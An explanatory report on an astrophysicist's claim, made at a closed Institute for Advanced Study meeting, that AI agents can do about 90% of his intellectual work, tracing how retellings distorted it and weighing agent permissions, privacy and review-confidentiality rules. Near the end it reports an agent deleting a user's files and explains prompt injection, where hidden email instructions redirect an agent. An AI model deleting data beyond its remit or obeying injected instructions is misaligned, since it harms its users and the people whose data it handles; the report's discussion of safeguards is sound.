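# The claim at the Institute for Advanced Study that AI agents can do 90% of a scientist's intellectual work

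## What was said at the meeting, and how it is known

In January 2026 the astronomer David Kipping sat in on a closed discussion at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on science. The senior astrophysicist who led it said that AI could now do about 90% of his intellectual work. Kipping described the meeting on his podcast within days, without naming him, and the figure soon spread well beyond astronomy. Scientists now argue publicly about how much of their work AI can do and how much of it they should hand over.

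Kipping is a professor at Columbia University, where he directs the Cool Worlds Lab, a research group. The group's Cool Worlds Podcast usually consists of conversations with other researchers, but he recorded Episode 30, "We Need To Talk About AI", alone. It runs for an hour and a quarter and is dated 1 February 2026. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, an essay on the programmers' site DEV Community that retells the episode at length, he has combined astrophysics with machine learning for about ten years and has used neural networks to look for planets that earlier searches missed. Eight years ago he stopped building such models himself because he could no longer keep up with the literature. He now uses AI to proofread papers, search the literature and fix broken code, but does not consider himself a heavy user.

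The Institute, founded in 1930, is a private research centre separate from Princeton University. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among its first professors. Each year its permanent faculty selects and mentors more than 250 postdoctoral researchers and other scholars, according to DrupalCamp NJ's *Institute for Advanced Study*, a profile on a software conference's website. Much of the work there is theoretical. An astrophysics professor at such an institute spends most of the day on reasoning, mathematics, writing and code, so "intellectual work" covers nearly the whole job. It would cover less of the job for someone who runs a laboratory.

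Accounts of how Kipping came to be at the meeting differ slightly, though both could be true. He writes in his description of the episode that he spent the week visiting the Institute, and that one meeting "shook me so much I felt compelled to make this special episode". According to the DEV Community essay, he drove to Princeton to give a colloquium, stopped by the Institute the next day out of habit, and walked into a closed meeting that a senior astrophysics professor had called. The date of the episode puts the visit in the last week of January.

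The other public details of the meeting's format come from that essay. About thirty people attended. The professor presented for forty minutes, a historian commented over Zoom, and an open discussion followed. Nobody filmed the meeting. Some of those present had written the programs, hundreds of thousands of lines long, that astrophysicists use to simulate galaxy formation.

### The tools under discussion

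A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code and calculations on request. Someone who uses one through a chat window has to copy the code it writes into a file, run it, and paste any error message back into the window.

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal, using tools such as a file system, a code runner, a browser or email. Suppose an astronomer wants to fit a curve to the changing brightness of a star. The astronomer first grants the agent permissions, meaning the rights to read, change or send things on the astronomer's accounts and machines. The agent then opens the data file, writes a short program, runs it, gets an error, changes the program and runs it again. After each step, the software returns the result to the model as text, and the model uses it to produce the next step. The loop stops when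 the model gives a final answer instead of another step. A mistake near the start can therefore affect every later step, and a user who sees only the final answer may not notice it.

Careful users build a routine around the loop. In slides for an invited talk, Ciuca (2026) starts a coding project with a file that records for the agent where the project is, what it is and what to remember. The next steps are a plan and then tests of the code, and Ciuca follows the work in a notebook. Ciuca's first question about any use of AI in research is whether the user has enough expertise to verify what the agent is doing.

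The professor relied mainly on two products. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and it shows each change the agent makes next to the old lines. Claude is Anthropic's family of language models, which researchers also run as an agent that writes and runs code. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* reports that he started with Cursor because he could see every change. As his trust grew, he began to find the display a nuisance and moved to Claude, which split a job into parts, worked on them in parallel and did not show him every edit. He kept OpenAI's GPT models as a backup and compared the systems' answers. So when he estimated how much of his work AI could do, he was probably thinking of work he no longer followed line by line.

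### What the professor claimed and what the room accepted

In the essay's version, he began with software, telling the room that AI writes code an order of magnitude better than people do and that its supremacy was complete. Nobody raised a hand to disagree. SmarterX's *The World's Smartest People Acknowledge AI Can Do What They Do*, a company blog post that also draws on the episode, presents the same point as the consensus of the room and uses the phrase "complete coding supremacy". The two versions are similar enough that some of this wording very likely comes from Kipping. Neither includes a measure, so "an order of magnitude better" could mean ten times faster, a tenth of the errors, or programs that a person could not have written at all. Physicists also use "an order of magnitude" loosely to mean "by a lot".

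Then he turned to his own case, which the two accounts word differently. According to the essay, AI can perform roughly 90% of his intellectual work. According to SmarterX, AI models could already do roughly 90% of what he could do. The essay's version is about the work he does. An agent might do 90% of that by taking over the algebra, the debugging and the first drafts, and still fail at the remaining tenth, which could be the part that makes him worth employing. SmarterX's version is about ability, and comes much closer to saying that the machine is his equal. Neither account shows which he meant, but the essay's version is more modest and fits better with a man describing how he works. Neither mentions agents, although he had been using them.

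He also reportedly said that the share might be 60%, or it might be 99%. This qualification appears only in the essay, and it changes the claim a good deal, because the range runs from a useful assistant to something close to a replacement. If AI does a share *f* of the work and takes none of its user's time, the same person can do 1/(1 − *f*) times as much work, which is 2.5 times as much at 60%, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%.

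However, somebody has to spend time checking the agents' work. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a piece of work takes a fifth as long as doing it. The multiple becomes 1/(1 − *f* + 0.2*f*), which is about 1.9 at 60%, 3.6 at 90% and 4.8 at 99%. On that assumption, the time spent checking matters much more than the difference between 90% and 99%. The only comparable figure in the essay is that heavy users produce three or four papers a year instead of one, which is a large gain but well short of tenfold.

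According to the essay, the estimate covered analytical reasoning, mathematics and problem-solving as well as coding. SmarterX reports a weaker claim, that those present thought AI was *approaching* in those other areas the level it had already reached in coding. The difference matters because a theorist's reputation rests on these abilities.

The concrete example of mathematical work that appears next to the 90% figure in the essay is Kipping's own, though a reader could easily take it for the professor's evidence. Mathematica, the long-established program for symbolic mathematics, had failed to solve one of his integrals. ChatGPT 5.2 solved it and showed every substitution, and a numerical calculation confirmed the result. The example is a good one, but it covers a single well-defined problem with an answer that a computer can test in moments, and much of a physicist's work is not like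 that.

The 90% was one man's estimate of his own work. No one else in the room offers a figure in either retelling, for themselves or for the profession. The others responded to particular points, and their responses varied. They raised no objection on coding. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, when the professor told them that he had given agents control of his email, files and servers, about a third raised their hands to show that they had done the same. That share is striking for January 2026, though some twenty people did not raise their hands.

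The mood is harder to establish. When someone asked about privacy, the professor answered that the advantage was too great for the loss of privacy to matter. He gave the same answer to a list of ethical worries that included lost jobs and energy use. According to the essay, Kipping summed up the atmosphere as "ethics be damned". The essay adds that the room concurred. It may have, but two thirds of those present abstained in a show of hands, which suggests that people differed more than "concurred" implies, at least in what they were prepared to do with their own accounts.

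The historian told the meeting that this was a historic moment and that somebody should document it. People in the room laughed, but Kipping did not.

The professor seems to have called his colleagues together to persuade them to use AI agents. He admitted that he had spent an enormous amount of time on trial and error, including hours of typing angrily at the machine in capitals. He argued that most people try an agent once, get rubbish and give up, while those who persist gain a large advantage over them. The essay concludes that the Institute was gathering a group for faster adoption. That may credit the Institute with one professor's plan, but he was fairly clearly advising his colleagues to start soon. His long practice also qualifies the 90%, which describes what an expert user got. A colleague using the same software for the first time would have got much less.

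Kipping called it "one of the most impactful scientific meetings I've ever been to", as quoted by SmarterX. In both retellings, the reaction to the presentation affected him most. He had thought his worries about AI were private, but eminent colleagues in the room were voicing them or nodding along.

### How far the account can be trusted

Everything public about the professor's remarks comes from Kipping. He heard them in a meeting that nobody filmed and recalled them in a spoken monologue some days later. Other people then wrote down what they took from the monologue. The two retellings agree on the main points: AI's supremacy in coding, the figure of 90%, and that the figure came from the person leading the meeting. Both also include a quip about the difficulty of finding a room with a higher average IQ. Their agreement is good evidence that Kipping said these things, but no evidence that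 he remembered the meeting correctly, because both depend on his memory.

He probably remembers the essentials correctly, but the exact phrasing he reports is less reliable. He recorded the episode within about a week of the meeting, and he knows the field and the people in it well enough to have understood what he heard. He also had reason to be careful, because anyone in the room could have contradicted him and he has to go on working with them. But he was badly shaken, by his own description, and was speaking on a channel with a million and a half subscribers. People in that state, addressing that many listeners, tend to remember the boldest sentences best.

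The essay needs to be read with more caution than Kipping's account, and it is the only source for several of the most vivid details: the thirty attendees, the hands, the historian on Zoom and the hedge. It contains some checkable errors. A note at the end wrongly dates the meeting to 2025, and the historian comments after the presentation in one paragraph but speaks first in another. The essay also describes three simulation projects, Enzo, Illustris and Gadget, as adaptive-mesh codes, which divide space into cells and refine them where more detail is needed. Enzo is one, but Gadget follows particles, and Illustris is a set of simulations that ran on a different code called Arepo. An astronomer would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it was probably introduced in the retelling. The author also adds their own arguments, some explicitly about matters nobody raised at the meeting, and the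 quoted remarks may not be verbatim.

The hedge "maybe sixty" is nonetheless likely to be real. The essay is written to alarm, and nearly every other choice in it makes the story bigger. Its writer had no reason to invent a qualification that makes the story smaller, and some reason to drop it. The SmarterX blog post does omit it, but someone earlier in the chain may have dropped it first, because the post reports a conversation on another podcast in which the company's founder, Paul Roetzer, discussed Kipping's episode.

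Outside reporting confirms the setting but not what was said. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a report for the journal *Science*, names the Institute for Advanced Study among the major institutions that "rushed to hold meetings" on language models and agents in science. It mentions neither Kipping nor the 90%, and the Institute may have held several such meetings. Still, the report makes Kipping's story easier to believe. Sokol found astrophysicists giving literature searches, code, telescope proposals and some problem-solving to Claude and similar agents, and he writes that talk comparing these tools with human researchers has grown much louder. Apart from its candour, a meeting like the one Kipping described would have been ordinary in that climate.

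The audience's silence is only limited evidence for the claims. People at such a gathering have mostly chosen to come, and those who choose to spend an afternoon on AI are more likely than their colleagues to use it. The speaker was also a senior professor, so any younger researchers in the audience whom the permanent faculty selects and mentors had a reason not to argue with him. But the people who had written the big simulation codes had the standing and the knowledge to object to the claim about coding, and by all accounts they did not. Their silence is better evidence for that claim than for the 90% claim, because nobody in the room could judge what share of another person's thinking a machine could do.

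Sokol reports a case in which an audience affected what a scientist would say about AI. He sat in on a discussion among nine scientists at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who disagreed loudly over whether AI agents have any taste in problems and whether their mathematics deserves trust. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of the centre's AI group, was among the most sceptical. The next day, alone with Sokol in his office, he said that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get the results much faster. He had not said this during the discussion because students were present. At the Princeton meeting, the presence of an enthusiastic senior colleague may similarly have kept some unfavourable views from being voiced.

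The theorist who gave the estimate was well placed to judge his own work, and he had used the tools heavily, paying hundreds of dollars a month himself. There is no sign that he had anything to sell. But he had put a great deal of effort into agents and was urging others to do the same, and people in that position tend to overestimate. Neither retelling mentions him listing his tasks, timing them, or comparing a month with agents to a month without. A range as wide as 60% to 99% suggests an honest guess at something he had never measured. Because Kipping withheld his name, nobody outside the room can ask him whether he meant hours, tasks or ability, or whether he had counted the time he spends checking.

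## How the report spread and changed in the telling

Kipping released the episode on Sunday, 1 February 2026. His notice on the Cool Worlds Podcast page mentions a meeting that shook him but doesn't give the 90% figure, so anyone who wanted the claim in his own words had to listen to the recording. Many people instead saw a clip that an account called vitrupo posted on X on 4 February. It had passed 675,000 views by the time the news site Decrypt wrote about the meeting. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have watched the clip to the end.

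Decrypt mainly covers cryptocurrency, and other cryptocurrency sites soon picked up its article. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Elite Scientists Admit AI Now Does Most of Their Thinking* (2026) reposts it under Decrypt's headline. A copy of that repost on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, is dated 6 February, so in five days the claim had gone from a podcast to a clip, an article, a repost and a second repost. *AI Takes Over Research Tasks, Scientists Voice New Fears*, from the cryptocurrency site BitDegree, retells the story in new words and moves further from what Kipping described. Essays and company blog posts followed, including the two long retellings by SmarterX and on DEV Community, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder talked about the meeting in a video on her YouTube channel.

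### What happened to the wording

The versions differ on who made the claim, whether AI can do the work or already does it, and how much of the work the claim covers.

| Version | Whose work or judgement | What AI does | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor, as reported in *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* | One professor, on his own work | "can now perform" his intellectual work | About 90%, maybe 60%, maybe 99% |
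| The same essay, two paragraphs later | One professor | "performs" his thinking | 90% |
| SmarterX, body of the post | One professor | Could already do what he can do | Roughly 90% |
| Decrypt's headline | "Elite scientists" | "Now does" their thinking | "Most" |
| Decrypt's summary, in the BitcoinEthereumNews repost | "Physicists and astronomers" | Outperforms people in coding and analytical reasoning | No figure |
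| BitDegree | "Many scientists" | Work they once handled themselves | No figure |

One man gave an estimate for his own work, but within days people were attributing it to "elite scientists". Other versions used "top physicists" or "leading researchers". Even the SmarterX post, which attributes the estimate to the person leading the meeting, has "the world's smartest people" in its title. The plural makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If thirty theorists had each estimated about 90% for their own work, that would be close to a survey. But as far as anyone has reported, the thirty people at the meeting listened to one colleague's estimate without offering their own.

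The change from "can" to "does" is easier to miss. Someone may believe that an agent could write most of his code and still write it himself, because he enjoys it or wants to know how it works. The professor had in fact handed over a good deal, and about a third of the room had given agents similar access to their accounts. That is evidence about use, but letting an agent into one's email is far from letting it do most of one's thinking. The word "thinking" also narrows the claim to its most alarming part. Intellectual work includes reformatting tables and hunting for missing brackets, which few scientists would mind giving up.

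Hurried copying between websites cannot be the whole explanation, because the claim also lost its qualifications within a single essay whose writer knew about them. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* first reports the estimate with its full range. Two paragraphs later it describes a man admitting that "a model performs ninety percent of his thinking". A later passage, about errors that several models might share, starts from the premise "if models produce ninety percent of the work". By then the essay has dropped the range, the word "can" and the single professor, and is discussing the work of science in general. The writer probably did not mean to mislead anybody, since it is easier to build an argument on a round number than on a hedged estimate by an unnamed man.

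Decrypt's headline conveys the amount better than the SmarterX post does. "Most" is true of 60%, 90% and 99%, so it roughly matches what the professor was sure of. The post's "roughly 90%" leaves out the range, so it sounds like a figure he had calculated.

### What Decrypt got right

Decrypt's report matches the fuller accounts in saying that the session was private, that it took place at the Institute, and that the people present did not dispute the claim about coding. Decrypt also reports Kipping as saying that some scientists had fully integrated AI, which fits the professor's own habits and the show of hands.

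Decrypt's statement about analytical reasoning has much weaker support. It says those at the meeting acknowledged that agents were "already outperforming humans" at both reasoning and code. SmarterX says AI was only approaching that level in reasoning. The DEV Community essay counts reasoning in the 90%, but doing most of a person's reasoning doesn't mean doing it better. The essay later says the scientists had conceded that models work "at their level or above", but this appears in the writer's own commentary on matters nobody raised at the meeting. Those at the meeting probably accepted that AI was better at coding, and Decrypt extended that to reasoning, on which the reports conflict.

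The verb "acknowledged" is also a problem because it suggests that people spoke up to agree. On coding, the essay reports only that nobody raised a hand to disagree. It describes the audience nodding at the 90% estimate, which is closer to agreement than silence is, but people also nod at a senior colleague out of politeness.

BitDegree also changes who held which opinions. Its summary says that those who attended worried about losing skills and about breakthroughs that humans might not understand. The DEV Community essay attributes the second fear to Kipping, who imagines a fusion reactor that a superintelligence designed and no person can understand. The loss of skills comes up in the essay partly in an account of talk over lunch, when people wondered how AI companies would recover their investments and whether they might raise prices once scientists could no longer manage without the tools.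 BitDegree's summary suggests an anxious group of scientists, while the essay describes a mostly eager one, closer to impatient with such worries. BitDegree's summary may still be partly accurate, because the essay says Kipping was shocked to hear worries he had thought private spoken aloud while the room nodded.

BitDegree also has "researchers" showing tools that produce code and research material from short prompts. Neither of the longer retellings mentions a demonstration.

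### Hossenfelder's video and the lack of other replies

Hossenfelder is the only named scientist known to have discussed the episode directly. Summify's *David Kipping*, an index of videos that mention him, includes her video *AI is changing the World Of Theoretical Physics, Fast*. Summify also offers a machine-made summary of the video under the same title. The summary needs careful handling because it refers to Hossenfelder as "he", contains a fragment of Russian in the middle of an English sentence, and treats what looks like a sponsor's advertisement for AI courses as part of her argument.

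With that caution, the video's outline is fairly clear. Hossenfelder starts from Anderson's 2008 argument that the abundance of data was bringing theory to an end. She argues that AI models have given the idea new force, and her main example is a theoretical physics problem that ChatGPT Pro solved. She expects theorists to spend less time producing results and more time interpreting results that machines produce. She also predicts a flood of mediocre papers within one or two years, and hopes that the pressure will eventually force the field to raise its standards.

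The Princeton meeting appears in this argument as supporting testimony. In Summify's version, a "room of astrophysicists" acknowledges that AI is now competitive with people in analytic reasoning and mathematical problem-solving. That is a stronger claim than SmarterX's "approaching" and a weaker one than Decrypt's "outperforming", though all three describe the same meeting. The summary also refers to "a discussion with" the astrophysicists, as though Hossenfelder had met them herself. She almost certainly took the story from Kipping, and the error more likely came from the software than from her.

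Her video adds a physicist's judgement that the claim is believable, which has some value because she trained as a theorist and can tell a hard calculation from an easy one. But neither her video nor any other retelling adds a second witness. The Institute does not appear to have commented publicly, and nobody else who attended seems to have publicly confirmed or disputed the account. Colleagues may have had good reasons to keep quiet about a closed meeting, but this means the people best placed to correct the mistakes in the retellings have not done so.

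Kipping then went back to ordinary interviews. His guest on 12 February was the Princeton astrophysicist Joshua Winn, and the episode notice mentions Winn's book on planets around other stars but not AI. The episode before the solo recording, released on 28 January, was a conversation with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. Kipping must have recorded it before or during the week of his visit, so he may well have been thinking about the larger questions around AI when he arrived at the meeting. That would help to explain why he took a talk about working methods to be a turning point for science.

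### The wider press

Later coverage of AI in physics was mostly independent of the claim. Physics World reported on a careers session for early-career physicists at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver. Malachi Schram of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Hilary Egan of the National Laboratory of the Rockies talked about AI for specialised jobs, such as detecting equipment failure and finding ways to retrofit old buildings. The Harvard theorist Matthew Schwartz then went much further and predicted an inevitable role for AI in physics. Unlike the professor at Princeton, Schwartz spoke on the record.

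The most substantial piece of journalism on the subject is Joshua Sokol's feature for *Science*, published on 4 June. Sokol looked at how astrophysics was coping with tools that might soon do much of its work. He thought the field was an unusually good test because most of it is already mathematics and data analysis, which language models handle well. It also promises few economic benefits and saves few lives, so astronomers have less reason than drug researchers to accept progress whatever the consequences. Sokol reasoned that if any science could work out a considered relationship with AI, astrophysics could, but he found the early signs mixed.

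Much of Sokol's reporting comes from a visit in April to the Center for Astrophysics, which employs more than 600 people. There he interviewed Cecilia Garraffo, who heads its AstroAI group, her deputy Rafael Martínez-Galarza, the astronomer Alyssa Goodman and the postdoc Rodrigo Córdova Rosado. They showed him what they had tried with Claude and ChatGPT, including successes and at least one complete failure. He also spoke to Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, about a surge in submissions. Sokol went from office to office offering anonymity to any graduate student who would talk, and one did. His sources lean towards people who already work with AI, as the audience in Princeton probably did, but most of them are named, and they disagree with one another in print.

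Sokol had also hoped to visit the Flatiron Institute, a privately funded centre for computational science in New York, where a group had built Denario, an agent system that produces whole research papers. After weeks of emails, a member of the institute's communications staff turned him down, explaining that the politics around AI and systems like Denario had become so fraught that his request had caused internal conflicts. At the Princeton meeting, by contrast, nobody objected when an enthusiast told the room that AI had won at coding.

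David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University and the Flatiron, had suggested that Sokol visit. Hogg posted a widely read defence of human research in February, days after Kipping's episode, but he was responding to an earlier event. In September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University had run Denario in the background during his talk, so that finished papers kept appearing on the screen behind him. The speaker told his audience, mostly graduate students, that graduate students were no longer necessary. Matthew Daunt, one of those students, went straight from the lecture to a meeting with Hogg, who remembers him saying "I'm not cattle". Astrophysicists were therefore already having this argument months before the Princeton meeting, and Kipping's episode brought it to a much larger public.

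Sokol's article then went through some of the same changes as the podcast. He had written that many scientists fear the death of astrophysics "as a human endeavor", but only if they let AI tools loose "in all parts of the scientific process". The headline of Udinmwen's (2026) TechRadar report, *AI tools could lead to nothing less than the death of astrophysics*, omits both qualifications. In the rest of the headline, researchers "predict" a bleak future for thousands of their colleagues, but none of Sokol's interviewees seemed sure whether their worries would look overblown or out of date within a year. The blog kottke.org quoted Sokol's full sentence about the death of astrophysics when it linked to his article, and a reader commented that the people interviewed "fall all over the spectrum".

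ThePrint's *Astrophysicists are asking if AI will take away their jobs* (2026) follows the feature more closely but changes a forecast. In Sokol's article, Schwartz extrapolates that language models may rival postdocs after another year of improvement. In ThePrint, he says that he could teach Claude to reach that level within a year, so a prediction about the technology becomes a claim about his own ability. ThePrint also has the cosmologist Minas Karamanis speaking to *Science*, although Sokol was quoting a blog post. It runs two of Karamanis's remarks together without the condition that separated them, so a warning about students who let a machine do their thinking seems to apply to students who struggle on by themselves. Readers can correct these errors by checking Sokol's article, but nobody outside the room can check the professor's 90% figure that way.

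## The case for handing research work to an agent

The argument for handing research work to agents, as the professor recommended, holds even if they can do well below 90% of it. Theorists spend much of their week on tasks that have to be done correctly but teach them nothing. An agent will do these tasks at any hour for hundreds of dollars a month. Theorists can then spend more time choosing problems and deciding whether the answers make sense, skills that take decades to learn.

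### How he came to trust the agents

*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* gives the fullest account of his practice, which began with the long period of trial and error. From it he learned things that no manual contains, such as how much work he could hand over at once and which confident answers to distrust. His point that most people give up too early is fair, but his success doesn't show how often persistence works, because anyone who put in the same hours and still got poor results had no reason to call a meeting.

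While he worked in Cursor, he could read each change before he accepted it. This let him catch individual mistakes, and after a few hundred changes he would have had a decent idea of how often the agent went wrong on his kind of problem. It is reasonable to base trust on such a record, and supervisors come to trust students in much the same way.

Once he moved to Claude, several parts of a job ran at the same time, and he could not follow every edit. Reading every line afterwards would have used up much of the time saved, so he stopped checking steps and checked results instead, as a supervisor does with a student.

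The weakness is that his record came from work he had watched. He stopped adding to it when he stopped watching, even though the tasks were probably getting harder and the companies kept replacing the models. The essay concludes, more gloomily, that the better the models perform, the less reason their users have to supervise them. That seems right about the incentive, but whether the incentive does harm depends on how good the remaining checks are.

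Using an agent may also remove one of the older checks on a paper. Scientists often bring in a co-author for a single calculation or help with an unfamiliar program, and that person usually looks over the rest of the paper too. If Claude does the calculation in ten minutes, the scientist doesn't need to ask a colleague. According to the essay, Kipping already publishes alone, which is unusual in his field, and he expects more people to do so.

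### What the permissions allow

Finally, the professor gave the agents access to his email, files, servers and calendar. The essay calls this "root access", the Unix term for an account that can do anything on a machine, though that may be a figure of speech. An agent that can search ten years of correspondence needs much less briefing than a chatbot, whose user spends a lot of time finding things and explaining them.

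Suppose a collaborator emails the professor a table of the times at which a planet passed in front of its star and asks whether a second planet is pulling on the first. The professor tells the agent to find the table, run the usual timing analysis and answer the email.

| What the agent does | Right it needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the mailbox and opens the message | Read mail | Text from unrelated messages also goes to the AI company |
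| Saves the table in the project folder | Write files | It overwrites an older version |
| Runs the timing program on the server | Run code | It misreads the table and gets a wrong result |
| Leaves a reply in the drafts folder | Write mail | The draft is wrong, but he can still correct it |
| Sends the reply | Send mail | The wrong result, or a private file, reaches someone else |

The rights to read, write and send carry different risks. Reading changes nothing on the professor's machines, but it usually copies the text to a company's computers. Writing can destroy files, though a good backup will restore them. Sending is irreversible, because nobody can take back a sent email. The right to run code normally lets an agent do whatever the account running the code can do, including deleting files and sending data over the network.

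Commercial products now let users set these rights separately. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: ask every time, read freely, take low-risk actions freely, or do everything the app supports. OpenAI says actions such as sending an email or editing or deleting a file may need a closer look. It offers the last level only for some individual apps or accounts, and not as a general default. The professor's arrangement, as the essay describes it, sounds like the last level applied to everything he had.

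### Whether agreement between models is good evidence

In the invented case, the agent could mistake a missing correction for evidence of a second planet. The Earth moves around the Sun, so light from the star reaches a telescope up to about eight minutes earlier or later than it would reach the centre of the solar system. Astronomers correct for this before they compare times. If the agent wrongly assumes that the collaborator has already made the correction, the planet will seem to run early at some times of year and late at others, as it might if a second planet were pulling on it.

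The professor used several systems to guard against mistakes. He solved a problem in Cursor, checked it in Claude and discussed the result with GPT. The essay likens this to peer review among three neural networks. The method catches some errors and costs almost nothing. When two systems give different answers, at least one is wrong, and the user knows where to look.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get a certain kind of problem wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail together one time in a hundred, and an answer they agree on is wrong at most about 1.2% of the time. But suppose half of each model's mistakes have a common cause, so that both give the same wrong answer 5% of the time. An agreed answer is then wrong almost 6% of the time. Adding a third model with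 the same pattern of mistakes would cut the error rate to about 0.1% in the first case but leave it at almost 6% in the second.

The models' answers may not have been independent, for several reasons. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, and the essay suggests that three models could all have learned the same flawed approximation from it. Cursor can also run models from several companies, including Anthropic, so "solved in Cursor, checked in Claude" may sometimes have meant that the same model did both. If GPT was given the earlier answer before discussing it, its assessment was not independent. Neither retelling of the episode mentions an attempt to measure these effects.

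In the planet example, all three systems would read the same table with the same missing label, and they might well make the same assumption about it. A one-line question to the collaborator would settle the matter. Checks like this, which use information from outside the models, are worth more than checking with another model. Other examples are Kipping's numerical test of his integral and planting an artificial signal in made-up data to see whether the agent's program finds it. Such checks are often quick, so an advocate of agents can accept the need for them and still argue that handing over the work is worthwhile. But they have to be part of the routine, and the professor's routine, as described, includes only the models.

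### The answer on privacy

When someone at the meeting asked whether he had at least read the terms of service, the professor said he didn't care, because the advantage outweighed the loss of privacy. This is defensible as a decision about his own affairs. Most academics already keep their email on a large company's servers for a much smaller benefit.

But a professor's mailbox also contains other people's material. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* makes the general point that anyone who connects an agent to email and a calendar should ask what happens to their family's and employer's data as well as their own. For a scientist, this data includes papers under review, grant proposals, students' records and colleagues' unpublished results.

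Reviewing has the clearest rules. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American astronomy, asks outside scientists to judge proposals in confidence. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) prohibits them from uploading any part of a proposal to an AI tool that the agency has not approved. NSF treats this as public disclosure, partly because a company might train its next model on the text. When it issued the notice in December 2023, NSF expected to revisit the policy as the technology changed.

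The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, went further. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using language models to analyse applications or write critiques, and requires them to sign an agreement to that effect. NIH's reason is that reviewers cannot be sure where the text will go or who will see it. The same rules stop a reviewer from showing an application to anyone else, including an assistant, without permission. This weakens a natural defence of the professor, that senior academics have always let assistants read their mail.

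Universities have passed the rules on to their staff. In *NIH Peer Review Process*, Columbia University asks Kipping's colleagues to follow the NIH ban. In *Notice to research community* (2023), the University of Rochester recommends following the NSF and NIH restriction for every other funder too, unless the funder gives written permission.

Journals have similar rules. Referees for the American Astronomical Society's journals receive each manuscript in confidence, under the society's *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing*. IOP Publishing, the publishing arm of Britain's Institute of Physics, bars referees from giving AI tools any part of a manuscript or any "associated communications", so they can't give an agent the editor's emails either. Medical editors leave more to the individual journal. In *Use of AI by Reviewers*, the International Committee of Medical Journal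 Editors, which sets standards for the field, warns that confidentiality may rule out uploading a manuscript unless the journal explicitly allows it.

Most of these rules seem to have been written for a person who pastes a document into a chat window. An agent with standing access to a mailbox may open a referee report while searching for something else, without its owner deciding to share it, and the owner may never know. That very probably still counts as uploading, since the text ends up on the same computers as if he had pasted it. If the professor reviews for any of these bodies, as nearly every senior astrophysicist does, giving the agent full access to his mail put him at serious risk of breaking a promise he had made.

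The essay also reports that he used AI to help screen applicants for graduate study, without letting it decide, and that he thought the outcome was the best of his career. Applicants' confidential files contain grades and letters of recommendation, whose writers expected a committee to read them. United States federal law also limits what universities may disclose from enrolled students' records, although a university can sign a contract that holds an outside company to the university's rules. A professor who pays for his own subscription usually has no such contract.

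Often no written rule covers a colleague's unpublished results, only an understanding that the recipient will keep them private. In the invented case, the collaborator sent a table to one astronomer, and an AI company received it too. Nobody asked the collaborator, who might not have minded, for permission.

The providers' terms offer some protection. According to *How to Connect Gmail to ChatGPT*, a guide from the email software company Drag, OpenAI does not train its models on data from connected Google apps, with narrow exceptions. One exception is mail content that appears in ChatGPT's response, which could include a draft reply that quotes the collaborator's numbers. Disconnecting the account stops further access but does not automatically delete what OpenAI already holds. NIH's objection would apply even if a provider firmly promised not to train on the data, because the reviewer still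 could not say who might see it.

None of these rules prohibits AI use in itself. AAS's *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* allow astronomers who write for the society's journals to use language models if they disclose it. The professor was free to hand over his own derivations, code and drafts, and the rules restrict him only when he hands over everything.

### The answer on ethics

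He gave the same reply to the ethical objections, including lost jobs and the concentration of power among billionaires, and there is a respectable argument for it. One astrophysicist's subscriptions barely affect these problems, so giving them up would help nobody, and better science benefits people who never use an agent. He may also have thought that rivals would use agents anyway.

However, the advantage he described went mainly to him, while most of the harms fall on others, so the size of his gain doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The point about one man's subscriptions also fails once he starts recruiting colleagues, because a practice that spreads through a profession does affect jobs and energy use. He may still have been right that the benefits are greater, but he would need to argue for it, and on Kipping's account he dismissed the question.

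### Mistakes, hostile messages and narrower access

Agents with write access have already deleted people's data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then posted that it had deleted files from her Mac. Meta builds such agents, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

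Incoming text is a separate danger, because an agent receives its owner's request and a stranger's email in the same form and can mistake instructions hidden in the email for its owner's. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An agent that can read mail from strangers, open private files and send messages has all the access a thief would need, and a professor's email address is usually public. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT to curb this kind of data theft, according to Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

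Advocates of agents have good replies to most of these objections, and the replies make their argument stronger than the professor's version. The simplest is to give the agent less access. In the invented example, the agent needs only one message, one folder and the timing program. The professor could forward it the message and give it a server account that can read the original data but not change them.

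An agent can also have its own mailbox. Nylas (2026), which sells email tools to software developers, offers accounts that let an agent send and receive mail under its own address, without access to a person's inbox. Colleagues then know when they are copying the agent into a message, which also addresses much of the consent problem.

The other common safeguard is to require the user's approval before the agent sends an email. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, ChatGPT displayed the exact email and waited for the writer to click "Allow". (It could not add an attachment, so the professor would have had to send his plot himself.) Approval protects against a bad reply but not against the risks of letting the agent read the mail, which it has to do before it can write an answer. People also get tired of approving things. Axios reports that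 Meta's executives worried about users approving requests by reflex, so Meta asks only about the more sensitive ones.

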